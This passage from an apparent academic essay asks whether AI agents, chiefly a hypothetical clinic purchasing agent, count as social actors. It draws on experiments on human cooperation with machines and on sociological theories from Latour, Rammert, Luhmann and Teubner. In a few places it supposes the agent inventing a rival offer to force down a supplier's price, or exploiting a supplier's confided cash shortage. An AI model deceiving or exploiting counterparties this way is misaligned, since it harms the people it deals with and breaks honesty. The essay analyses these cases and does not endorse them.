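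There are other possible explanations. Heyselaar suggests that people may now assume that all computers share information through the cloud, in which case they might have been polite on both machines. Both groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group did in the original study, which fits this explanation but would also be expected if people simply liked the tutor. Heyselaar also couldn't obtain the original model of computer. I think the original result may also have been partly luck, since it rested on about ten people per group. The new study had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but could easily have missed a small one.

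Whichever explanation is right, the result counts against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially, whatever their experience. If the explanation is novelty, people may eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too.

### Cooperation when money is at stake

People can be polite to a computer without giving anything up, so economists have tested whether they will give up money. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2022) reviews 138 experiments on how people deal with automated agents. It finds that people generally behave more rationally towards them than towards other people, and respond less socially and emotionally. An earlier version of the review (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants shared less with automated partners in three games and felt less guilty about exploiting them. In another, people who could profit by misreporting a coin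 toss were more likely to lie to a computer. In a third, however, people were unwilling to obey an order to destroy a tower that a robot had built if the robot protested and started "sobbing".

In experiments like these, people may cooperate less with a machine because it plays badly, not because it is a machine. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, avoided this problem by using only human players and telling some of them that their partners were machines. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every player received tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. A player therefore did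 best by contributing nothing, but the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

Players who believed they were playing with machines contributed less, by an average of 2.4 to 4.0 tokens a round (95% confidence interval). Researchers call this gap the machine penalty. It persisted when players could pay only to reward one another or only to punish one another, although each option raised contributions. The gap disappeared when both options were available. Makovi and colleagues tentatively explain this by noting that people who received rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if testing what they could get away with. The possibility of punishment seems to have discouraged this.

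The machine penalty reduces cooperation but doesn't eliminate it. When only rewards were available, players took 47% of their opportunities to reward partners they thought were machines, compared with 73% for partners they thought were human. These rewards weren't necessarily kindness, since players may also have used them to get larger contributions from the machines.

It also matters who gets the machine's earnings. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, looked at 160 earlier studies and found that 132 of them told participants nothing about this. In their own experiment, with 1,198 people, participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one of which was better for themselves. The proportion of unselfish choices depended heavily on what the experimenters had told them:

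| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants are not told | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Even the last figure probably overstates people's generosity towards machines, because some unselfish choices increased the total amount of money, which people may value for its own sake. When an unselfish choice did not increase the total and no human benefited, only 3% to 5% of participants made it, which von Schenk and colleagues attribute to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

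Much apparent generosity to machines is therefore generosity to the people they act for. A supplier that gives a clinic's purchasing agent a fair price, for example, may simply be treating the clinic fairly.

### Language models

The machines in most of these games could not discuss a deal with their partners, but language models can. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds, and they knew whether that partner was a person or a machine. The researchers gave each artificial agent one of three personas. Selfish agents looked after themselves, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents weighed both interests but slightly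 favoured their own.

People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with both selfish and cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents always kept their promises. Participants who played with the cooperative agents disagreed about whether other people would return the agents' generosity or exploit it.

Some of the machine penalty remained even with fair agents. Participants agreed to cooperate with them more often than with human partners, but also broke those agreements more often. This suggests that they felt less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, people can cooperate with machines as often as with humans and still think they owe machines less. What people think they owe machines matters more to whether machines are social actors than how often people cooperate with them.

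After the game, Wang and colleagues asked participants about their partners' minds. Participants rated all the agents below human partners for experience, the ability to feel. For agency, which the researchers define as the ability to act and take responsibility for one's actions, they rated fair agents about the same as humans and cooperative agents higher. In an older survey that Chugunova and Sele describe, people did not attribute minds to robots and denied that robots could experience moral right or wrong. The results may differ because the machines differ, but Wang's participants were rating partners from a short game, not stating a general view of AI. Their ratings also don't show whether they thought an agent should have rights or owe duties.

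How people respond to a machine also depends on what they think it is. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI produced more closeness than people did, but only when it was labelled as human. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that when AI partners were given a gender, people showed similar gender biases towards them as towards humans.

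### Does it matter what the machine remembers?

An agent's personalised knowledge depends on memory, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of memory. Wang's participants met a new partner in every round, so they had no history with any partner. Makovi's participants kept the same partners for 20 rounds, but those partners were people, and the experimenters did not vary what they could remember.

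Research on longer interactions gives only indirect evidence. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025) found that most of the human-like behaviours it examined, such as expressing empathy, first appeared after several turns of conversation. In a study with 1,101 people, these behaviours predicted how human-like users found the models. But Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it as less intimate and likable with each conversation. Neither result shows what difference it makes if the system remembers the user.

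Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, suggest that memory could make bad treatment feel worse. Their example is an agent that has come to "know" a user over time and then seems to ignore or exploit something sensitive the user told it. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one. A supplier who had mentioned a cash shortage to the purchasing agent might feel betrayed if the agent later used that information to force down a price.

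An experimenter could test the effect of memory by giving people the same model with or without a record of their earlier dealings with it. The answers would have to be equally useful in both cases, since people might otherwise just prefer the better service. To test the effect of autonomous knowledge, the experimenter would also need an agent whose owner had typed in the same facts. If people treated this agent the same as the one that remembered, the origin of an agent's knowledge would not explain how people treat machines, though it might still matter to a theory of social actors.

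### Norms of respect

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery describe a spectrum from interpreting a system socially to treating it as a social actor. Any artefact is social in a broad sense, because people give it meaning. A website that colour-blind people can't use may seem to exclude them, but they will probably blame its designers. People more readily see intention in an interactive system, such as a self-checkout machine that seems to publicly shame a customer for scanning something wrongly. Their reactions are likely to be even stronger if the system imitates a person, for example by expressing emotion or playing the part of a friend or therapist.

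A system moves along this spectrum when it uses social cues, such as human mannerisms, or when it appears to have more agency, for which it might start conversations or respond to its surroundings without instructions. In 2024, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery wrote that language-model agents were not yet genuine social actors, because they did not pursue goals by, for example, talking to people unprompted. They were describing what the systems do, whereas the spectrum describes how people see them. Their claim is also becoming outdated. Wang and colleagues mention agents made by the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers, much as our purchasing agent does.

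AI developers often judge a language model by whether its output is helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery argue that this misses how a system treats someone in a particular situation. A fitness app's message congratulating a user on taking no steps today may be inoffensively worded, but it could still hurt someone who is ill in bed. They propose judging systems by whether they treat people with respect, in ways that support their need to feel autonomous, competent and socially valued. Nagging, for example, would threaten a person's sense of autonomy, and unnecessary help could make her feel incompetent. They add that slights that would be trivial alone can do harm by accumulating over a long relationship.

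There is some evidence that people do mind such things. Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024), in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, asked 80 smartphone users about times when they had disliked how an automated system spoke to them. Eleven of the users then recorded notifications that bothered them for a week, and took part in interviews and workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics in their examples:

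- playing on people's emotions, for instance by making them feel guilty;
- being pushy;
- "mothering" them, like a worried parent;
- being passive-aggressive.

Participants also disliked inappropriately chummy language, obviously false personal concern, and messages that embarrassed them in public.

The researchers asked for bad experiences, so we can't tell from the answers how common they are. Reeves and Nass hold that people respond socially because they automatically accept what seems real, but the users who complained about false concern could see that it wasn't real and were annoyed anyway. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery say that participants knew that neither the system nor its designer necessarily meant any offence, but still tended to describe the system as treating them rudely.

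### What treatment can prove

If Reeves and Nass are right, the politeness experiments give us no reason to think that computers really are social actors. On their account, a few lines of text are enough to set off a social response, so people would respond this way whether or not the computer was a social actor.

The machine penalty doesn't show that machines are not social actors, either. Makovi's participants held back from partners they thought were machines, but those partners were all human, and so social actors on any of the theories we have discussed. Participants treated these partners differently because they falsely believed them to be machines.

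We can conclude from people's behaviour that a machine is an actor only if we assume either that treating something as an actor can make it one, as some theorists hold, or that people's responses reliably indicate whatever makes something an actor. The second assumption is more plausible for considered judgments than for habits. For example, a supplier might have dealt with the purchasing agent for two years, understand roughly how it works and still insist that it keep its word. Her reasons might be good, but then those reasons, rather than her treatment of the agent, would support the conclusion that it is an actor.

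Even when people treat a machine as a social actor without thinking about it, the people who build it can still have duties as a result. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery argue that how a user feels treated "carries its own moral weight", whether or not the system can intend offence. If an app sends a lonely person the message "I miss you" to make her feel guilty for not opening it, the company is exploiting a reaction it could predict. Saying that she should have known the app had no feelings would be a poor excuse, since the company chose those words because they work even on people who know that.

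The case is less simple if an agent composes a hurtful message from its own records, because nobody at the company chose the words. The company may still have a duty to foresee and prevent such messages, but the user's hurt feelings don't show that the agent has a duty too.

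## Is it enough that a machine changes what others do?

People's responses to a machine can't by themselves show that it is an actor, so some sociologists look at how it changes what other people do. When the purchasing agent refuses a price, a supplier has to decide whether to lower it. Under the least demanding definition of an actor, this effect on the supplier is enough to make the agent one.

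### A door that closes itself

This account comes from actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and others developed in the 1980s. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner later adapted its vocabulary to law. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) explains the account with the door of a building in Paris. Visitors leave the door open, and the heat escapes. The occupants could train every visitor to shut it or hire a porter, but a porter costs money and may wander off. So somebody fits a door-closer. If it has a strong spring, the door slams, and people learn to go through quickly and not to follow too closely behind anyone. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it takes its energy from whoever pushes the door, so Latour's grandmother and little nephews can't get in without help.

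People have delegated a task to the door-closer, and it imposes certain behaviour on them, which Latour calls prescription. To find out what a thing does, he suggests imagining what people or other things would have to do if it weren't there. By that rule the closer does a porter's job, and Latour describes both in the same terms. He makes a similar comparison between a man waving a red flag, a dummy waving one, a road sign and a speed bump, which differ in many ways but all get drivers to slow down. In a later book, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025), he defines an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference".

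The word "network" reflects the idea that nothing acts alone. Latour's car sounds an alarm until he fastens his seat belt, and he credits his good behaviour to himself, the car, its engineers and the police together. He thinks sociologists struggle to explain how society holds together because they count only people and their rules, and leave out things like a self-closing door, which stays shut all winter even though many of its users would have left it open.

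### Tsvetkova's argument

Tsvetkova, in *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, applies a similar test to a smaller class of things. Her argument has four steps:

1. Intelligent machines take in information, make decisions and carry them out, so they are actors.
2. They do this in social spaces, such as online communities, city traffic and family homes.
3. Whatever an actor does in a shared social space is social, because it can affect other actors, if only indirectly.
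4. Therefore, intelligent machines are social actors.

An ordinary door-closer presumably fails at the first step, since it makes no decisions. But robot vacuum cleaners pass, and so do programs that follow "simple if-then scripts". Tsvetkova accepts that a person or company is always behind the machine, but doesn't think this prevents the machine from being an actor.

Weber would have rejected the third step, since his colliding cyclists affect each other without acting socially. Tsvetkova could reply that she is trying to decide what social scientists should study, and that they would miss a lot if they kept to Weber's definition. That seems right, but they can study something's social effects without calling it an actor, as historians have done in writing at length about how the contraceptive pill changed marriage.

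### What machines do to groups

Plenty of evidence shows that machines change what others do. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on groups of people and machines. They explain that a machine can change what happens in a group because it behaves differently from a person in the same position, because people behave differently towards it, or because its presence alters how people treat one another.

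The review's clearest figures concern Twitter, now X, and are several years old. Automated accounts, or bots, made up an estimated 9% to 15% of users. In one study, 76% of interactions were between humans, 19% went from bots to humans, 3% from humans to bots, and 2% were between bots. People seldom engaged with the bots, which still inflamed political arguments by aiming provocative messages at well-connected users. Bots linked equally to true and false stories from unreliable sites, while people preferred the false ones.

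Trading algorithms correct mispricings and help buyers and sellers find each other, but many of them react in the same way to the same news. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that the algorithms worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, though they didn't cause it. On Wikipedia, bots are far fewer than human editors but make a disproportionately large share of the edits, mostly by following simple rules. When a bot that removes vandalism went out of service, human editors and other tools eventually removed the vandalism, but more slowly than usual.

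One experiment in the review is evidence against counting a machine as a social actor just because it changes what others do. Groups of people had to coordinate their choices across a network, and they did so faster when the researchers put bots that behaved slightly randomly in central positions, even when people knew the bots were machines. The bots' random moves helped the group get away from poor solutions, so a machine can change what many people do without knowing anything about them.

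The Wikipedia research also shows that people can adjust to a machine without regarding it as an actor. Editors who object to a bot that polices their contributions mainly dispute the norm it enforces. Tsvetkova and colleagues take this to suggest that editors see the bot as an extension of its owner.

Their own definition of social behaviour is slightly stricter than the one in Tsvetkova's essay, because it requires influence in both directions. This excludes the speed bump, which stays the same however people drive, but not an office thermostat. Staff open the windows when the room gets too warm, the thermostat turns up the heating in response to the cold air, and they open more windows.

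### Knowledge with nothing to do

If having an effect on others is enough, the purchasing agent is a social actor, but not because of what it knows. If a technician wiped the agent's store tonight, it would still order gloves on the usual date, the suppliers would respond, and it would be just as much an actor as before. A script that reordered gloves whenever fewer than ten boxes remained would also qualify. For Latour, so would the clinic's store cupboard, because its size limits how much the manager can buy at once.

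The bridging premise, that whatever acts towards others from knowledge of its own is a social actor, is therefore true on this view, but only because *anything* that affects others is an actor. Latour could say that the agent's knowledge makes further differences, which a good description would include. For example, a supplier may stop bluffing when she finds that the agent remembers her last three bluffs. That is a good reason to mention the agent's memory, but the memory concerns how the agent acts, and the agent already counts as an actor without it.

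### The critics and the reply

The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this approach in their 1992 essay *Epistemological Chicken*. Sociologists have their own ways of finding out what people think they are doing, but to describe what a thing contributes, they must either rely on scientists and engineers or make something up. Collins and Yearley concluded that treating things as actors gives technical experts back an authority that sociologists had learned to question. This objection seems weaker against artificial agents than against door-closers. A sociologist could run the purchasing agent with and without its store and see what changed, and the engineers who built it might be no better at explaining the result.

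Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use machines, agrees that people and machines shape each other but denies that they do so in the same way. In her early research, which Schrape describes, she filmed highly educated people, including AI founder Allen Newell, struggling with a photocopier. The users could see the whole situation, while the copier could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. Suchman also stresses that people set up these arrangements. The purchasing agent can take in far more than a photocopier could, but the manager can still replace it or wipe its memory, and it can do neither to her. An account that describes them in the same terms may obscure this difference.

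The sociologist Pinch, whose examples include traffic-calming devices, wants to put intention and meaning back at the centre of the sociology of technology. A speed bump may be a victory to the parents who campaigned for it and a nuisance to an ambulance driver. We would miss that difference if we recorded only that cars slow down.

Defenders can reply that actor-network theory is a method of description. Researchers who use it try not to decide in advance who or what matters, but they needn't believe that doors have thoughts. Latour does call his substitution test a "descriptive rule". Coeckelbergh (2009) likewise holds, in *The Public Thing*, that things can join what Latour calls the collective without having agency. This is a good defence of the method, but it means that we can't use the method to determine whether the purchasing agent is an actor in any sense that the critics would dispute.

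Latour sometimes seems to propose more than a method, as when he calls the divide between humans and nonhumans untenable. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, reads him as claiming that people and things are equal in what they are, not only in how we should study them.

### Degrees of agency

Rammert agrees with Latour that we shouldn't simply reserve action for humans, but thinks that he flattens the differences between kinds of action. With his colleague Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, he distinguishes three levels of agency, each of which comes in degrees:

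- **Causality:** the behaviour has an effect. At this level, a cash machine that hands over banknotes does the same thing as a bank clerk.
- **Contingency:** the person or machine could have acted differently. At the low end it selects from options set in advance, and at the high end it generates its own.
- **Intentionality:** the language of beliefs, desires and intentions applies to the behaviour. At the low end we ascribe simple dispositions, and at the high end complex reasoning in these terms guides what happens.

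People don't always act at the highest level either. A clerk may count out banknotes by habit and start thinking about it only if something goes wrong. Rammert says only 5% of what people do involves reflected intentions. The figure looks like a guess, but he is surely right that much of our behaviour is routine.

The purchasing agent reaches the first level once it causes a supplier to send a van. It ranks high on the second level because nobody gave it a list of options that included ordering gloves a week early from this particular firm. The agent's own knowledge first matters at this level, since without its delivery records it would have had no reason to choose that option. Rammert also associates this level with systems that change their own programme of action in ways whose consequences others can't immediately see. That description fits an agent that learns from dealings its manager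 never reads about.

The third level is harder to judge. Rammert says that a chess program can't literally intend to win, but that its makers can build it as if it did. Instead of defining intention, he suggests looking at whether people use intentional language to control or interpret the system. By this standard, the purchasing agent qualifies. The manager tells it what to aim for, and suppliers explain its silence by saying it is holding out for a better price. But this is partly a test of how people talk, and people can credit a machine with more than it has. Schrape recalls that some users attributed emotions to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked by picking out keywords.

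Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer have since given a better argument, which Schrape reports. People's intentions are less individual than they suppose, because people often follow scripts learned from their culture, such as how to complain in a restaurant. If a shared script can guide a person's intentional action, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer see no compelling reason why a script in technical form couldn't do the same in a machine.

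Schrape extends the scale to five levels. He separates choosing between given options from generating new ones, and adds "cognitive transfer" at the top, the ability to apply experience from one part of life to another. John Boyd Dunlop, for instance, had worked with rubber as a vet before he developed an air-filled bicycle tyre. The table shows roughly where three machines might stand, including the lift controller that learns when a building's staff arrive.

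| Level | Door-closer | Lift controller | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing between given options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating new options | No | Barely | Yes |
| Acting intentionally | No | No | Disputed |
| Transferring experience | No | No | Perhaps |

Transfer depends on varied experience. Schrape describes each person as a meeting point of countless social threads, whereas the purchasing agent has little more than two years of orders. Still, it might learn from a caterer that firms are more flexible at the end of the financial year, and try the same approach with the glove supplier. In March 2025, Schrape judged that publicly known AI systems were limited at the top two levels. AI systems have become much more capable since, so those levels no longer reliably distinguish people from machines.

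We can't tell from either scale where social actors begin. We could draw the line above the lift controller, but we would need a reason from outside the scales. The levels also don't measure whether an agent acts *towards* anyone. A rover that plans its own route across Mars might score as highly as the purchasing agent, though it has nobody there to deal with. Rammert could say that sociologists don't need a dividing line to describe what each participant contributes. That may be good enough for research, but a supplier who wants an agreement honoured needs to know whether the agent is the kind of thing that can be bound by it.

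### Factors and agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, prefers to keep the word "agent" for people and use another word for things. He is concerned with moral agents, which he defines as beings that can reason about right and wrong, are expected to behave morally, and are responsible for what they do. A speed bump meets none of these conditions, though it may save lives. Brey calls anything that helps determine a moral outcome a "moral factor". A traffic controller and a speed bump are both intentional moral factors in road safety because they are there to slow traffic, while a pothole that happens to slow it is an accidental one.

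Brey judges concepts by whether they draw attention to something important without hiding something else. Calling a speed bump a moral agent draws attention to its moral importance, but hides the difference between having an effect and having a reason. The planners, not the bump, intended drivers to slow down. The label also hides the fact that we can argue with a person who behaves badly, but can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

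We could speak in the same way of "social factors", meaning things that shape social life without acting in it. This seems to describe Twitter bots and trading algorithms well, and it would give Tsvetkova enough reason to study them.

Brey's account fits the purchasing agent less well. Suppose the agent invents a rival offer to push down a price. Neither its designers nor the manager intended this, so by Brey's definitions the agent is an accidental moral factor, like the pothole. Unlike the pothole, though, the agent may have chosen this lie because of what it had learned about the supplier. The manager can also tell the agent why it mustn't lie, and it may behave differently next time, which is more like arguing with a person than repairing a road. Brey partly anticipates such cases by suggesting that machines capable of moral decision-making might be "quasi-moral agents", which resemble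 moral agents but lack free will and can't feel praise or blame. The purchasing agent may be one, in which case calling it a factor leaves out much of what is distinctive about it.

### Machines with people in them

Perhaps the relevant unit is the machine together with its users, rather than the machine alone. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) argue in *The social turn of artificial intelligence* that an online platform and its users can form a single goal-driven agent, a hybrid of people and machines that they call a social machine.

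One of Cristianini and colleagues' examples is the ESP game, which pairs strangers online and shows them the same picture. Each has to guess what label the other will give it. The players can't communicate, so their best strategy is to type the most obvious word. They are playing for points, but the game as a whole produces accurate labels for pictures. Cristianini and colleagues report that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. They think YouTube's recommendation system works similarly. Viewers are looking for something to watch, and the system learns from their choices how to keep people watching.

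Cristianini and colleagues define an agent as anything that can choose between actions that affect its environment. An agent is autonomous if its own internal processes determine the choice based on its past and present interactions, and goal-driven if it does better than chance at bringing about some outcome. The people inside a social machine needn't share its goal or even know it has one.

Rammert also attributes action to both people and machines. He asks who flies a plane full of tourists to Tenerife, and finds that the pilot, the air traffic controllers, the airline and the autopilot all contribute. The automatic landing system sometimes prevents the pilot from intervening.

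If hundreds of clinics' agents bought from suppliers on one online marketplace, the marketplace might likewise push prices towards a level nobody had chosen. The knowledge behind those prices might be spread so widely that no single agent had it. But even if the marketplace were itself an agent, the clinics' purchasing systems might be agents too. YouTube's viewers are still social actors while they use the site, even though Cristianini and colleagues compare users to cogs because users can't control the whole system.

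It is also unclear whom a social machine acts towards. If YouTube's viewers are part of the agent, then it acts on part of itself when it recommends a video to one of them. An agent can pursue a goal without involving anyone else, and Cristianini and colleagues say that an ant colony building a nest also behaves intelligently in their sense. So they make a better case that platforms with their users are agents than that they are *social* actors.

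### The price of a wider society

Coeckelbergh sees the attraction of including machines in society. Care robots, for example, could change how we look after old people and what we think good care is, whether or not the robots have agency or rights. He thinks if we see people and things as a single collective, we can ask how to live with such robots, instead of having to choose between treating them as slaves and giving them rights.

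But in his view, our belief in the absolute value of human beings depends on a strict distinction between humans and everything else. If we follow Latour in giving up that distinction, he warns, we lose the metaphysical basis for human dignity. We could still care about people's suffering, but we could no longer say that they have rights simply because they are human.

This would matter most for people who lack the abilities that philosophers often cite to explain human dignity. If dignity depends on being able to reason, it is hard to see why a newborn baby or someone with advanced dementia should have it. Many people think that being human is enough in these cases.

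However, we may not have to give this up to describe machines as Latour does. A porter and a door-closer can both keep a door shut, but the porter can also be cold, bored and badly paid. We can object to this on his behalf without denying that the door-closer does the same job. Coeckelbergh's worry has more force against the further claim that there is no fundamental difference between people and things, though even if believing that claim has bad consequences, they don't show that it is false.

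Brey has the more modest worry that if we call things like screwdrivers agents, we will lose sight of what is special about people, who can form beliefs and desires and choose to act on them. He gives no evidence for this prediction. People have long called acids agents of corrosion, and this does not seem to have had that effect.

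## Can a society make a machine an actor by treating it as one?

A society can turn a piece of paper into money by accepting it as money, and some sociologists think it makes actors in much the same way. On this view, nothing is an actor until others credit it with actions, but in principle they could do this for almost anything. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner, 2007) retells how a church court at Autun in France tried some rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop. The rats' lawyer argued so well about procedure that the court couldn't decide how much time to give them to appear, and the rats won by default. Latour, by contrast, counts a door-closer as an actor because it changes what visitors do, whatever they think of it.

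### Addresses for communication

The view owes most to the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communications, not people. In a similar way, a game of chess consists of moves, though there would be no game without players. Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021), in *Unlocking Luhmann*, explain that every communication combines three selections:

- **information**, or what someone communicates out of everything they might have, such as that it is raining;
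- **utterance**, or the choice to communicate it, for which there will be some reason, such as wanting to stay at home;
- **understanding**, or someone else's grasp of the difference between the two.

A rumbling stomach gives us information, but we don't treat it as having chosen to tell us. Understanding in Luhmann's sense doesn't have to be correct. If a friend mentions the rain just to make conversation, and you think he is trying to get out of a walk, communication has still taken place.

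Suppose a supplier gets a message from the clinic refusing her price for gloves. She learns that the price is too high. She also assumes that somebody chose to refuse, perhaps hoping for a discount, and she words her answer accordingly. To answer, she has to attribute the refusal to someone. Luhmann calls that someone a "person", meaning an address for communication with expectations attached, not a human being with a body and a mind. *Between social science and cognitive science* (Langford, 2025) describes this kind of person as the link between a mind and a social system. Your colleagues can't read your thoughts, so they deal with the person they know from what you have said and done.

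An address needn't belong to a human being. Luhmann regards an organisation as a chain of communications that includes a description of itself and to which people attribute actions. When a hospital board votes to close a ward, people say that the hospital closed it, and the board has to take that into account in later decisions. Luhmann disagrees with Weber's view that companies never act, and holds that saying they do is more than shorthand for what their members do.

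### Why Luhmann stopped at people and organisations

Luhmann did not extend this treatment to machines. According to Teubner, he thought that the historical success of organisations justified treating them as actors, and that rats and computers had no such record. He also held that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning, and that communication is impossible without consciousness. Baraldi and colleagues explain that physical events can affect communication only through someone's conscious mind, so a leaking roof becomes a topic only when somebody notices it. Organisations meet this condition because conscious people take part in their communications.

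These reasons don't settle the matter for the purchasing agent. Machines can acquire a record of success. The claim about meaning concerns what goes on inside the machine, which is odd for Luhmann to rely on because his definition of communication leaves out what the sender thinks. The third reason is the strongest, but the agent's refusal passes through a conscious mind as soon as the supplier reads it. Esposito (2017) points out in *Artificial Communication?* that Luhmann himself later left open whether working or playing with a computer could be communication.

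### Teubner on coping with uncertainty

Teubner sees no compelling reason to stop where Luhmann did. He argues that personifying something helps people cope with uncertainty. If you can't work out why something behaves as it does, you can treat it as a partner and ask how it will respond to you. You will still be uncertain, but you can act, watch the reaction and draw conclusions.

This usually involves three presumptions:

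1. **Black box.** People stop trying to find out what happens inside the thing and study how it responds to them.
2. **Double contingency.** They assume that its choices depend on theirs, just as theirs depend on its choices.
3. **Addressability.** They assume that they can speak to it and that it can answer. They often go further and assume that it understands them, reflects on what it does and has its own view of the world.

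Teubner calls these presumptions fictions, which can be useful even if they are false. He notes that this resembles Dennett's view of belief, but Dennett wants to predict rational behaviour, while Teubner wants to explain how people decide what to do next, whether or not anyone involved is rational.

The glove supplier has good reason to make the first presumption about the purchasing agent. She can't see its records, and the clinic's manager has never read them, so the supplier names a price and sees what happens.

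The second presumption is useful because the agent keeps a record of how the supplier behaves and bases its offers on what it expects her to accept. The weather is also hard to see into, but it does neither of these things, so nobody gains by bargaining with it. If the supplier gives way at the second refusal today, the agent may refuse twice next month. She therefore has to think about what the agent will learn from her as well as what it will do.

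The third presumption is easy to make with an agent built on a language model. If she writes that her own costs have risen, the agent's reply will address that.

### A reason to treat the agent as a partner

The agent's knowledge matters here, whereas it didn't on Latour's view. If the clinic used a script that reordered gloves whenever fewer than ten boxes remained, the supplier could work out the rule after a few orders and would no longer need to think of the script as a partner. If the clinic used a new copy of the purchasing agent, she could ask other suppliers how that model usually bargains. But the clinic's agent has personalised knowledge, so dealing with another copy won't tell her what this one remembers. Its knowledge is also autonomous, so she can't count on anyone at the clinic or the software company to know it. Usually she can find out only by dealing with the agent.

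Teubner adds that persons have biographies. An address starts as little more than a name and becomes richer as experience accumulates. After two years of bargaining, the agent has a reputation among suppliers that a fresh copy would lack. If the supplier heard that a technician had wiped the agent's store, she would be wise to treat the agent as a new buyer.

Teubner's theory therefore doesn't support the bridging premise. In his theory, people make an agent an actor by treating it as one, and the agent's own knowledge only gives them a reason to do so.

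This reason seems to depend on ignorance. A technician who could read the agent's notes and predict its every offer would not need to treat it as a partner, so the same agent would be an actor for the supplier but not for the technician. Yet a human buyer doesn't stop being an actor when someone reads her diary. Teubner could reply that the buyer may change her plans if she finds out, so whoever read the diary still has to think about how she will respond. The same is true of an agent that can learn that its notes have leaked. But if the technician could predict the agent completely, Teubner would have to say that whether something is an actor depends on who is dealing with it, which he may accept but Weber would not have.

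### Actants and hybrids

Teubner thinks that only people and organisations can satisfy the third presumption. He therefore borrows two terms from Latour for nonhumans that can't.

An **actant**, as Teubner uses the word, is a nonhuman thing with which people assume double contingency and little else. His example is playing chess against IBM's computer Deep Blue. A player has to consider how the computer will respond if she moves her bishop, but not whether it wants to win. Latour seems willing to treat all kinds of natural objects this way. Teubner suspects that only a narrower range make satisfactory partners, chiefly adaptable software and domesticated animals.

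A **hybrid** is an association of people and actants. The actant contributes behaviour that people can't fully predict, and the people contribute the ability to explain, negotiate and promise. The supplier can treat the purchasing agent as an actant when she is haggling over a routine order. If she wants an apology, or an assurance about next year's business, she will probably ask for the manager. The manager may then have to defend early orders that she would never have placed. Teubner would compare the manager to a company director, who acts for the company rather than for herself. He expects trouble in both cases, because representatives don't always want what is best for those they represent.

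Teubner considers the objection that a hybrid is just the people in it, since they do all the talking. He answers that the nonhuman part influences the people so strongly that the hybrid develops preferences unlike those of a person or group acting alone. The clinic's loyalty to certain suppliers might be an example, if it came from the agent's records and nobody on the staff shared it.

That is a good answer, but it makes the hybrid the actor. The agent would only contribute to the hybrid's actions, as a legal department contributes to a company's. For the agent to be an actor in its own right, others would have to distinguish its actions from the clinic's. A supplier does this if she complains to the manager, "Your agent promised me one thing and you're telling me another."

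Teubner's distinction also reflects the machines of his time. He assumed that people would have to supply the communicative skills, but a purchasing agent built on a language model may write better letters than the manager does. If the agent still needs the manager, it is because suppliers want someone who can take responsibility for a promise.

### Different criteria in different parts of society

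Latour pictures new actors joining a single collective, whereas Teubner thinks that law, markets, politics and morality each have their own criteria for who or what counts as an actor. In the early twentieth century, for example, trade unions were powerful in politics but, unlike the companies they faced, were not legal persons. Some economists deny that a firm is an actor at all, although the law gives it rights. Teubner predicts that software that rationally pursues its preferences may enter certain markets and perhaps the courts, but will probably not enter politics, "let alone the sites of morality and religion".

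The purchasing agent would fare differently in each setting. In a market, a seller mainly wants to know what a buyer prefers and how much it will pay, and the agent can answer both questions. A court wants to know whose legally protected interests are at stake, and these seem to be the clinic's. The agent may know more than anyone about the price of gloves, but it wouldn't get a vote on the health budget, because people expect voters to have to live under the result. A supplier who blames the agent for inventing a rival offer presumably thinks it could have seen what was wrong with lying.

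If Teubner is right, there is no single answer to whether the agent is a social actor. A trader and a moral philosopher could then disagree about it without either being mistaken. But we still wouldn't know whether any part of society has chosen good criteria.

Teubner says that personifying animals helps to protect them from us, while personifying electronic agents creates powerful new centres of economic action, from which society may have to protect itself. He does not think that society rewards machines for their qualities by admitting them as actors.

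### Communication without understanding

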